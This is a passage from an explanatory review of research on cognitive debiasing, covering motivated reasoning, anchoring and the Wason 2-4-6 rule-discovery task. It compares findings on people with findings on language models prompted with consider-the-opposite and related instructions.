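Given what she believes, a sound study has a 0.74 chance of finding no deterrence (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and a 0.26 chance of finding a deterrent effect. If the study does find a deterrent effect, the probability that it is sound falls to about 34%. She therefore has good reason to trust a study that finds no deterrence more than one that finds it, even if their methods look identical. If she followed the instruction to imagine the opposite result, she would have to ignore this reason.

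Her belief should still shift toward each study's finding. After reading the study that finds a deterrent effect, she should be about 83% sure that there isn't one, down from 90%. If she then reads a study that finds no effect, she should return to 90%. Prior knowledge can therefore justify some of the gap in the ratings, but it can't justify becoming more certain after reading one study on each side.

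Lord, Lepper and Preston's instruction is therefore most useful for someone whose starting opinion rests on little evidence, or who, like a reviewer for a scientific journal, must judge whether a method is sound before deciding how much to believe the result. An expert who has a well-supported view and gives equal ratings to studies for and against it could be ignoring useful information.

### Language models with and without a side to defend

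A language model may not have a strong opinion on capital punishment that could bias how it judges a study, so researchers have sometimes given models one. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash and colleagues (2025) gave eight models personas that differed in political or social identity. The models then judged whether news headlines were true and interpreted numerical evidence, including evidence on gun control.

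The numerical task has a correct answer, unlike the question of how convincing an invented study is. Suppose crime fell in 60 of 80 cities that banned carrying handguns and in 18 of 20 cities that didn't. That is 75% of the cities with a ban and 90% of those without one, so the figures count against the ban. A reader who favours gun control may see that 60 is larger than 18 and conclude that the ban worked, without calculating the percentages.

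Dash and colleagues found that models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited that persona. Models with personas were also up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Prompts meant to reduce the bias mostly didn't work.

This resembles the failure of the general appeal in 1984, but there is another possible explanation. Telling a model to act as a partisan and then to reason without bias gives it conflicting instructions, and a model that still reasons like a partisan may be following the first one well. The experiment is good evidence that a persona can distort how a model reads data, but weaker evidence about whether a prompt can correct a bias the model has without a persona.

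Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested ten models without personas. They gave the models the materials from four earlier experiments on political opinion, in which researchers had encouraged people either to be accurate or to side with their party. In those experiments, encouraging accuracy did not change people's opinions of a 2007 energy law, but it helped counteract politicised information about fracking and carbon nanotubes.

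Pate and colleagues found that no model's average answers across the conditions correlated strongly with people's. They excluded several models from many of the comparisons because those models gave too few usable answers. The results suggest that encouragement to be accurate or partisan does not affect models the way it affects people. The models could still be biased, since answers that differ from people's can still favour one side.

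Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, studied what models do when evidence conflicts with expectations. They gave models sets of findings that could not all be true. A simple example would be three proteins, each at a high or low level, and three findings that each say a different pair has different levels. At most two of those findings can be true. In the actual task, one answer agreed with more of the findings, while another agreed with fewer but fitted what a biologist would expect.

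When Zeevi and colleagues stated the findings as plain logical constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best-supported answer in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When they presented the findings as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often chose the answer that biologists would expect, while GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected. Since Claude Opus 5 could do the logic, a reminder to count the findings on each side may help on tasks like this. But a model, like the criminologist, may have some reason to trust expected results more.

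*Style over Substance?* (2026) varied the wording of scientific papers while largely preserving their content, and asked models to review them. With the default prompt, the models preferred the more confidently worded version in 36% of comparisons and the other version in 4%. A shorter prompt gave almost the same result. Model reviewers can therefore respond to features that have little to do with a paper's quality, but the experiment did not test whether they favour a welcome conclusion.

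No study from 2026 appears to have reversed a paper's conclusion while keeping its method fixed, then compared a general appeal to be open-minded with an instruction to consider the opposite. This would be easier to do with models than with people. Someone who has read one version of a study will remember it when reading the other, but a researcher can have a model rate each version in a separate conversation. The difference between the two ratings would directly measure the effect of the conclusion. The researcher could also ask the model how it would have rated the study if the result had been reversed, and compare that answer with its actual rating of the reversed version.

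## Estimating a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number

Anchoring is easier to test than bias about the death penalty because researchers can pick a number that has nothing to do with the answer and see whether estimates move towards it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen 65 estimated 45% on average, and those who had seen 10 estimated 25%.

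### The anchoring index

The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995, compares the gap between two groups' estimates with the gap between the anchors they saw:

Anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group sees the number 100 and gives a mean estimate of 130, while another sees 200 and gives a mean of 170. The index is (170 − 130) / (200 − 100) = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The wheel-of-fortune experiment gives 20/55, or about 0.36. Researchers often use medians instead of means so that a few extreme guesses don't distort the result.

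The index measures bias, not accuracy, as does the gap between the two groups guessing beans. In the example above, it is 0.4 whether the true value is 150 or 500. Extreme anchors also make the index hard to interpret. People asked whether Gandhi lived to 140 then give higher estimates of his age at death, but 140 is so far from any sensible answer that even a large shift in their estimates produces a small index.

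### Why warnings and prizes fail

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes several failed attempts to reduce anchoring. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, offering a prize for the best estimate didn't help, and neither did warning people about the effect, even when they were told its direction. Expertise isn't much protection either. When Northcraft and Neale had experienced estate agents inspect and value a house, changing the listing price moved their valuations by more than $7,000, almost 10% of the house's value.

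*What have I just done?* found that anchors influenced even people's estimates of how many stairs they had just climbed. It found no evidence that people's knowledge of their own behaviour reduced the effect.

The failed warnings fit Wilson and Brekke's view that people need to know the size of a bias as well as its direction to correct it. People have difficulty guessing how much an anchor has shifted their estimate.

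Mussweiler and colleagues mention one exception, in which Kruglanski and Freund found less anchoring among people who expected others to evaluate their answers. However, people could solve the problems in that study by working through the probabilities, and they can't work out Gandhi's age at death that way. Extra effort may therefore reduce anchoring only when people have a method that gives the answer.

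### Facts that fit the anchor

Mussweiler and Strack call their explanation of anchoring selective accessibility. Suppose someone asks whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. To answer, people consider whether the price might be 40,000 and search their memory for facts that fit, such as the high price of a Mercedes or a BMW. When they then give their own estimate, those facts are the easiest to recall, so the estimate comes out too high. A low anchor would have brought cheap cars to mind instead.

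If this is right, people need to recall facts that don't fit the anchor. Asking them why the anchor is wrong might help them do that, but a warning doesn't supply any such facts. Chapman and Johnson tested this by asking people whether the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election was higher or lower than the last two digits of their social security number. Some people then listed a reason that fitted the anchor, some a reason against it, and others none. The anchor had no significant effect on those who gave a reason against it, but affected the other two groups.

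Selective accessibility is probably only part of the explanation. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants and finds that people avoid adjustments that seem extreme. Participants were less likely to move beyond a given distance from the anchor when that distance was close to the largest adjustment allowed. For example, a move of 6 may seem drastic when the limit is 7 but modest when it is 20. Thinking of reasons against the anchor might not remove this reluctance, because a person can be convinced that a number is much too high and still hesitate to move far from it.

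### Sixty car experts and an old Opel

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the request for contrary reasons on 44 car mechanics and 16 car dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove to each expert's workplace in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with 160,000 kilometres on it. The experimenter said his girlfriend had dented the car and he wasn't sure it was worth repairing. The expert could inspect the car throughout the conversation.

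The experimenter then told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the others about 5,000 marks. He asked each expert whether this was too high or too low. He also told half of all the experts that a friend had called the figure too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and asked them, "What would you say argues against this price?" Finally, he asked every expert what the car was worth.

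| Average estimate, in marks | After 2,800 | After 5,000 | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Reasons against the anchor | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Asking for reasons cut the gap by two-thirds. The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, but each average comes from only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

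Whether the experts' estimates also became more accurate depends on which price they had in mind. Before the experiment, an independent expert had said that the owner could sell the car to a dealer for 3,300 marks, and that buying it from a dealer would cost 4,500. When the experimenter asked for reasons, the average error of the group means fell from 522 marks to 344 measured against the lower price, but rose from 1,459 to 1,544 measured against the higher one. Asking for reasons brought the group means closer together but barely changed the midpoint between them, which was about 3,000 marks either way.

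A mechanic might also have given a high figure out of politeness to a possible customer, and felt free to lower it once the customer invited criticism. Mussweiler and colleagues doubt this because the request for criticism also raised estimates after the low anchor, and valuing the car more highly would not have risked offending its owner. Experts who listed more reasons against the high price also tended to give lower estimates, although this correlation was weak and did not appear for the low price.

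The friend's opinion is harder to rule out as an explanation, because only the experts in the second row heard that somebody else thought the price was wrong, and in which direction. A condition that mentioned the friend's opinion without asking for reasons would have shown how much of the effect came from hearing that opinion.

### What the reasons do

A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues gives a less favorable account of how the step works. They asked 31 students how likely Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely his opponent Oskar Lafontaine was to be nominated. They told the students that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked the anchors, which were 20% and 80%. Some students then listed three arguments for each event, some listed three against, and some listed none.

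Arguments for an event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates did not change significantly. With only about ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

This suggests that listing reasons shifts the estimate separately, while the anchor's influence remains. With the Opel, the experimenter always asked for reasons that countered the anchor, so the two influences partly cancelled out. Listing such reasons can make an estimate worse if the anchor had little effect or was close to the truth. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that people may correct for an influence that does not exist.

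The results for supporting reasons conflict. Such reasons made no difference in the experiments that Baron reviewed or in Chapman and Johnson's, supposedly because people had already thought of them, but they did move the students' estimates about Kohl. Wildermuth (2008), in *The application of Federal and Texas State sentence ranges*, asked people to choose a criminal sentence after seeing a recommended one. Giving reasons either for or against the recommendation reduced anchoring. Perhaps people who had to give any reason at all thought more about the crime and less about the number. If so, the instruction may sometimes help mainly by making people look at the case, rather than by making them look at the other side.

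### Later tests and training

The largest of these tests is *Designing to Debias* (2020), in which Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues gave two short scenarios to 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one, participants set the maximum number of days an employee should get to answer a citizen's email. In the other, they rated an employee's performance out of 100. Some participants also had to give two reasons why the anchor was too high or too low. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose two because long lists can backfire and the people they consulted beforehand found a third reason harder to think of.

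| | Low anchor | High anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email, no reasons | 3.7 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Days to answer an email, two reasons | 5.2 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Performance rating, no reasons | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.6 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.7 | 81.6 | 9.8 |

The gap shrank by 31% for the emails and 47% for the ratings, so the step helped without a researcher present, though less than it had with the car experts. When Nagtegaal and colleagues looked at managers separately, the step did not significantly change the managers' responses to the high anchor for emails. The researchers had not planned this comparison and had too few managers to detect small effects. Neither question has an agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the estimates improved.

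Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Adame (2016) as evidence that considering the opposite can work online as part of a training process. Their own participants had no training, which suggests that training isn't always necessary. They also report that an educational intervention Cantarelli, Bellé and Belardinelli tested on public servants in 2018 did not overcome anchoring. Lee, Dunbar and colleagues (2016), in *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game*, studied more ambitious training, with a game and a slideshow, and tested people immediately and four weeks later. Such training explains the bias as well as offering ways to avoid it, so its results are a poor guide to what a single instruction does.

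### Telling a model to ignore the number

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) ran one of the first broad tests of anchoring in language models. They used 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict everyday events such as share prices and the weather. GPT-4 had an average anchoring index of about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people answering the same questions.

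The models followed the numbers most closely when the numbers came from a named forecaster. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a prediction of either 60°F from "Tom" or 76°F from "Sally". Lou and Sun asked each question 30 times per condition, first without further instructions and then with one of four prompts meant to reduce anchoring. The table shows how far apart the average answers were after the two predictions, which differed by 16 degrees.

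| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7°F | 15.3°F |
| Reason step by step | 15.0°F | 15.9°F |
| State general principles first | 15.5°F | 14.8°F |
| Ignore the prediction | 13.9°F | 15.6°F |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 15.0°F | 14.9°F |

None of the prompts helped much here, and results were mostly similar on the other eleven questions with named forecasters. The main exception was a question on which telling GPT-4o to ignore the prediction more than halved the prediction's effect. That instruction may have been less effective because it described the prediction as an expert's, which is a reason to take it seriously.

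Lou and Sun also showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. With Tom's 60°F and Sally's 76°F in the same prompt, it answered 68.5°F on average, close to the 68°F it gave with no prediction. Showing both brought its answer close to the original on the eight questions where one prediction was above the original and the other below it. When both were on the same side, the answer stayed far from the original. On one such question, GPT-4 answered 6 with no prediction, about 9 or 12 after seeing one prediction, and 10 after seeing both.

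Showing the model both numbers works differently from telling it how to think. Like asking for several estimates at once, it lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. But the second number has to err in the opposite direction from the first, and a user who has only one suspicious number can't easily supply one without already having some idea of the answer.

### Unfamiliar facts and irrelevant numbers

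GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by now, and their answers to questions about share prices and the weather are little evidence of how plainly irrelevant numbers affect a model. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used DeepSeek-R1 to help write 100 questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Sixty followed the usual procedure, in which the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number. One of these was about how much water the world's avocado farms use each year. The other forty began with an unrelated number, such as the number of socks in a drawer before a question about the number of trees in the Amazon.

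The average index on the higher-or-lower questions ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for a very small Llama model. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6. Reasoning models and larger models generally did better. With unrelated numbers, Qwen3 in thinking mode showed a clear effect on 5% of questions, compared with 61% for the smallest Qwen model.

They then tested several remedies on two small models. Some were general instructions, such as to "think cautiously". A more specific prompt told the model to work out its own criteria for the answer, as if it had not seen a reference value, and then rethink. The table shows the percentage of questions on which anchoring was still clear.

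| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, higher or lower | Llama-3.1-8B, unrelated number | Qwen2.5-7B, higher or lower | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 29% | 43% | 35% |
| Think cautiously | 38% | 34% | 47% | 38% |
| A relevant background fact | 43% | 62% | 38% | 43% |
| Rethink and answer more accurately | 37% | 41% | 55% | 38% |
| Work out own criteria first | 19% | 33% | 35% | 50% |

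Working out criteria first helped both models on the higher-or-lower questions, while thinking cautiously helped neither. A second attempt can't explain the difference, because the models also got one when Huang and colleagues simply asked them to rethink. As in the experiments on people, a specific step worked better than a general appeal. Fine-tuning the two models on unbiased answers reduced the overall share of anchored questions by only one to three percentage points.

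None of the prompts reduced anchoring on unrelated numbers, and several appear to have increased it. But for these questions, Huang and colleagues measured how much the answer changed when the number was present, regardless of direction, so a move away from the number would also count as anchoring. The background facts may also have introduced new anchors. One, meant to help with a question about plastic waste, gave the number of households in the UK as 27.8 million.

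### More reasoning and restating the number

Huang and colleagues concluded that reasoning offers some protection against anchoring, but their reasoning models also differed from the others in size and training. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied how much the same model reasoned before answering. The experiment tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on five management scenarios for each of six biases. The models answered on a scale with either seven or eleven options.

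Of the six biases, only anchoring consistently ran in the same direction as in people. On average, the anchor moved answers by 16% of the scale's length, or about one option out of seven. More reasoning did not reduce it. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote no reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with thinking turned off and an average of 620 at the highest setting, but was about as susceptible to the biases either way.

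These findings cover only a limited amount of reasoning. Kraishan allowed the models up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and two models ignored the limits. A model that wrote many thousands of tokens, or used them to look up comparable cases, might do better. Kraishan's result still deserves more weight here than Huang and colleagues' comparison, because turning thinking on and off in the same model is a fairer test of reasoning than comparing different models.

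Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models, but the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The average reduction was also small, at 0.015 on a measure where the anchoring effect was 0.163, so about nine-tenths of the bias would remain even if a larger experiment confirmed the result.

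It isn't obvious why restating the number should help. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it was less anchored, which might suggest that leaving the number out of the reasoning would help. Both findings can be true, since a model that relies on a number is likely to mention it. Neither paper tested the closest equivalent of the Opel experiment, which would ask the model why the particular number is too high or too low.

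### When following the number is reasonable

GPT-4's answers about Ottawa may not have been biased. A forecaster's prediction is evidence about the weather, and a model whose only other information is last Sunday's temperature should probably take the prediction into account.

How much attention depends on how accurate each source is. If the two sources make independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best combined estimate gives the prediction this weight:

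w = σ²(own) / (σ²(own) + σ²(prediction))

Here σ is the typical size of each source's error. Suppose the model's own estimate of 68°F is typically off by 6 degrees and the forecasters' predictions by 3. The weight on a forecaster's prediction is then 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8. The model should answer 61.6°F after Tom's prediction and 74.4°F after Sally's. The gap between these answers is 12.8 degrees, and GPT-4's actual gap was 12.7.

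The weight in this calculation is the anchoring index, so an index of 0.8 can be either a serious bias or the correct response to a good source. GPT-4o's index on the same question was 0.96, which would make sense only if there were reason to think the forecasters' errors were about a fifth the size of its own, but the prompt contained no information about their records.

On questions where both predictions were higher than GPT-4's original answer, Lou and Sun count its increased estimates as a remaining bias. But two forecasters who both expect a higher number give a good reason to raise an estimate. Lou and Sun compared the new answers with GPT-4's original ones, not with the actual outcomes, so their results don't show whether following the forecasters made GPT-4 less accurate.

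Many other anchors carry some information too. Last year's performance rating is relevant to this year's, and a car owner may have a rough idea of what his car is worth. In Huang and colleagues' higher-or-lower questions, the anchors ranged from half to twice the true value, so a model that can't estimate how much water avocado farms use would probably do better by staying close to the anchor than by ignoring it. In Lieder and colleagues' bounded-rationality model, stopping near an anchor can be a sensible use of limited time when further thought would improve the estimate too little to be worthwhile.

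If a user tells the model to ignore the prediction, though, a model that still follows the forecaster has failed to do what the user asked, even if its answer is accurate. The user may have a good reason for the instruction, such as wanting an independent second opinion. The number of socks in a drawer is no evidence about the number of trees in the Amazon, so any consistent movement towards it is a mistake. GPT-4o showed a clear effect on 37% of the higher-or-lower questions but only 13% of those with an unrelated number. The two kinds of question used different measures, but the difference suggests that much of the apparent anchoring in stronger models may come from treating a plausible number as a hint.

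## Finding a hidden rule by testing examples

The experts who valued the Opel had to answer without finding out whether they were right. In the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, people can test an idea as soon as they think of it, and many still settle on a wrong one.

### Wason's game

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. They could announce a rule once they felt highly confident about it. If it was wrong, he told them so and they carried on.

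The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", which is broader than most people's first guess. The table shows a short game played by someone who guesses that the numbers must go up by two.

| Triple tried | Fits the guess? | Answer | What the player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | The guess may be right |
| 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes | The guess may be right |
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Yes | The guess may be right |
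| 6, 4, 2 | No | No | The guess may be right |
| 2, 4, 7 | No | Yes | The guess is wrong |

A triple that goes up by two always gets a "yes", because its numbers increase. The descending triple doesn't fit the guessed rule, so the "no" it gets is consistent with the guess. Only 2, 4, 7 shows that the guess is wrong, because it gets a "yes" without going up by two each time.

Six of the 29 students announced the right rule at their first attempt, after trying eight triples on average. The 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average, and one student never announced a rule. Wason also divided the number of triples that contradicted a student's stated ideas by the number that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. By Jhaveri and colleagues' count, 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

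Students did not always drop a rule after learning it was wrong. In more than half the cases, the next triple they tried still fitted the rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first said that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two.

These figures don't show that contradicting tests caused the success. The six students may have been better at the task in other ways, and they also tried more triples. To find out, researchers have to change how people test their guesses and see whether more of them find the rule.

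### When a fitting test can refute a guess

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to the usual reading of Wason's results. They used the term "positive test strategy" for the habit of trying examples that fit one's guess, and pointed out that such an example refutes the guess if the answer is "no". Whether a "no" is possible depends on how the guess overlaps with the true rule. The table again uses the guess that the numbers go up by two.

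| True rule | Fits the guess but gets a "no" | Breaks the guess but gets a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | None | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | None |
| Numbers that go up by two | None | None |

If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", a player who tries only triples that break the guess will never discover the mistake. Under the rule Wason chose, players miss their mistake if they try only triples that fit the guess.

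Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess when the player doesn't know how the two rules overlap. If the guess covers about as many cases as the true rule, and each covers a share p of all cases, then:

Chance that a fitting test refutes the guess = ((1 − p) / p) × chance that a contradicting test refutes it

Fitting tests are therefore better when p is below one half. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have it. Examining someone the rule picks out has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake, compared with 4.4% for someone it passes over, because the 40 missed patients are spread among 900 people. The first chance is nine times the second, which matches the formula for p = 0.1.

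The formula doesn't favour testing triples that fit the guess in Wason's game, because the guess is far too narrow. About one triple in six is in increasing order, but very few go up by exactly two. Advice to contradict one's guess helps when the guess is too narrow and hurts when it is too broad, and players usually don't know which it is.

### Telling people to disconfirm

Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney found in 1977 that telling people to try to disconfirm their ideas did not help them solve a simulated research problem. However, people who tried to falsify their ideas on their own initiative did better than those who tried to confirm them.

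Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) then tried several approaches to the 2-4-6 task. They easily persuaded people to look for disconfirming evidence, but this did not help them find the rule more efficiently. Introducing the idea of looking for such evidence only after people had formed a strong hypothesis didn't help either. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses at every step made them do worse.

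One likely reason is that an instruction to contradict a guess doesn't specify how. A player who thinks the numbers go up by two could try 90, 7, 31. If the answer is "no", the rule could be that the numbers must increase, that they must be even, or that the gaps must be equal. Trying 2, 4, 7 makes the gaps unequal but keeps the numbers increasing, so the answer is much easier to interpret.

Gorman and Gorman (1984) found in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* that people told to disconfirm their guesses did solve the task significantly more often than people told to confirm them or given no strategy. The disconfirming group also obtained more evidence against its guesses. Unlike in most earlier experiments, participants learned only at the end whether a rule they had announced was right.

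The result did not carry over to a broader rule. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2–4–6 Task*, used the rule "the three numbers must be different". People given the instruction tried more triples that contradicted their guesses, but did not solve the task significantly more often. To find the limit of this rule, a player has to try a triple with a repeated number, such as 5, 5, 9, and trying to disprove a guess doesn't by itself make a player think of one.

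### Two rules and opposites

In their last experiment, Tweney and colleagues asked people to find two related rules instead of one. Triples in increasing order were "DAX" and all others were "MED". Players heard one of these names after each test instead of "yes" or "no", and far more succeeded. Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, report success rates of about 20% in the ordinary game and over 60% with two rules. The improvement also appeared when Gale and Ball called the two groups "fits" and "does not fit", so the names themselves don't explain it. When the rule was "three different numbers", Gorman and colleagues found that the DAX and MED version raised success from 21% to 88%.

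According to Klayman and Ha, people in Tweney and colleagues' two-rule game made even fewer tests that they expected to fail. They tried examples of DAX to test the DAX rule and examples of MED to test the MED rule. A triple such as 6, 4, 2 fits a player's idea of MED but not their idea of DAX, so players can test triples both inside and outside their DAX rule without trying to prove themselves wrong.

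Gale and Ball found that trying at least one descending triple helped to explain why people with two rules did better. In the short game above, 6, 4, 2 did not refute the guess, so it probably helps by drawing attention to the order of the numbers. Their later experiments support this. About 75% of people given 6, 4, 2 as an example of MED at the start found the rule, compared with about 20% of those given 4, 4, 4 and 34% of those given 9, 8, 1.

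Training people to think in opposites leads them to find such triples on their own. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) tests a procedure in which people name a property of 2, 4, 6, write down its opposite, and try a triple with the opposite property. A 2023 experiment had found that this procedure helped, but it compared trained people only with untrained people, so the benefit could have come from looking closely at the first triple. In the 2025 experiment, 60 people learned the full procedure, 60 learned only to list properties and try triples that had them, and 60 had no training.

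Given three attempts to announce the rule, 78% of the people who used opposites succeeded, compared with 38% of those who listed properties and 37% of those with no training. The opposites group tried more descending triples and tested the same idea less often, but didn't vary the gaps between the numbers more than the other groups did. They also tried fewer triples before each announcement than untrained people, so they succeeded by choosing better tests.

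The instruction to disconfirm also changed which examples people tested, but usually didn't help them find the rule more often. The more successful versions helped players find a particular informative contrast. However, Branchini and colleagues used only one hidden rule, and 2, 4, 6 is clearly ascending, so "descending" is an obvious opposite to think of. Their training may help less when the rule depends on a property that players wouldn't think to list.

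### The same game with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues used more varied rules. Their 80 test games paired each of 20 starting triples with four rules it fit. For example, 89, 67, 13 was the starting triple in four games, whose hidden rules were "all prime numbers", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing". Each game lasted 45 rounds of guessing and testing, and the model was never told whether its guesses were right. A game counted as solved if another language model classified any of the guesses as matching the hidden rule. These classifications agreed with a human check 99% of the time.

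The I:C ratio is the number of contradicting tests divided by the number of fitting ones, pooled across all the games. Counting stops at the first correct guess, so unsolved games have the most influence because they contribute all 45 tests. Wason's figures aren't directly comparable because he averaged the students' individual ratios and compared each stated reason with all later triples as well as the current one.

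Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to this measure. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But some are narrow. If a model guesses "contains a prime" when the rule is "all prime numbers", it can discover its mistake by trying 7, 8, 9, which fits the guess but gets a "no". The ratio would count this useful test as a sign of bias.

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted both prompts from the research on people. In the opposites prompt, they ask the model to pick a feature of the example and imagine a triple that is "opposite with respect to that feature". They also explain that if the new triple still fits, the feature is probably irrelevant, and if it doesn't, the feature may be crucial. In the two-rule prompt, they ask for a DAX rule and a MED rule at every guess, and the answers to tests become "DAX" and "MED".

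The table shows the percentage of games solved, with the I:C ratio in brackets.

| Model | No advice | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 (0.15) | 36 (0.35) | 40 (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 (0.19) | 48 (0.26) | 58 (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 (0.14) | 61 (0.54) | 60 (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35 (0.32) | 46 (0.48) | 50 (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50 (0.36) | 59 (0.37) | 58 (0.81) |
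| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 (0.66) | 78 (0.75) | 78 (0.77) |
| Average success | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| **No thinking mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 (0.35) | 6 (0.30) | 8 (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 (0.72) | 29 (0.90) | 13 (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 (0.50) | 36 (0.63) | 10 (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 (0.37) | 38 (0.50) | 20 (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11 (0.25) | 16 (0.17) | 14 (0.34) |
| Average success | 19 | 25 | 13 |

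The headline rise in success from 42% to 56% is an average over the two prompts in thinking mode only. In the other five configurations, the opposites prompt raised success by about six percentage points and the two-rule prompt lowered it by six. Both changes were statistically significant, but neither prompt significantly changed these models' I:C ratio. Across all eleven configurations, average success rose from 32% to 39%.

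These models are old by late-2026 standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost three-quarters of the games without advice and gained only five points from either prompt, so current models may have little to gain on a game this simple.

### Why the prompts helped some models

The two-rule prompt helped people more than any other change to the task, but it seems to have been too hard for models that answered straight away. Without advice, Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off guessed the rule correctly before any tests in 18 of 80 games. When it had to state two rules, it did so in only eight, and it solved none of the other games after testing. The opposites prompt helped these models make better use of their tests. After at least one test, the five configurations together solved 29 of 400 games without advice, 58 with the opposites prompt, and 18 with the two-rule prompt.

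The benefit also depended on the hidden rule. In thinking mode, the two-rule prompt raised success on rules about signs, such as "all negative", from about 14% to 72%, but lowered it on number properties, such as "all prime numbers", from about 65% to 57%. The opposites prompt raised success on both, to about 26% for signs and 71% for number properties. (These figures are approximate because the paper's counts by rule add up to a few games fewer than its totals.) Having to describe the triples that don't fit may lead a model to think of positive numbers when every number in the starting triple is negative.

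Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the gains. Qwen3-8B wrote much more per turn with either prompt. But Qwen3-14B solved 58% of games with the two-rule prompt and 34% without it, while writing almost the same amount. QwQ-32B also improved with the opposites prompt, even though it wrote less.

More contradicting tests don't guarantee more success either. In a simpler version, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models in thinking mode a list of equally likely rules and only four tests per game. The opposites prompt roughly doubled the I:C ratio of the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but the success rate stayed at 79% for one and rose from 77% to 79% for the other. The smallest model's success rate rose from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version was too easy for better tests to help much.

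The scoring is another reason for caution, because it counts a single correct guess in 45 turns as success. A prompt that makes guesses more varied could therefore raise the score even if the model later abandons the right answer. Jhaveri and colleagues also didn't test a general appeal such as "keep an open mind", so their results show that specific steps can help but not that a vaguer instruction would have failed.

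### Training on the prompted moves

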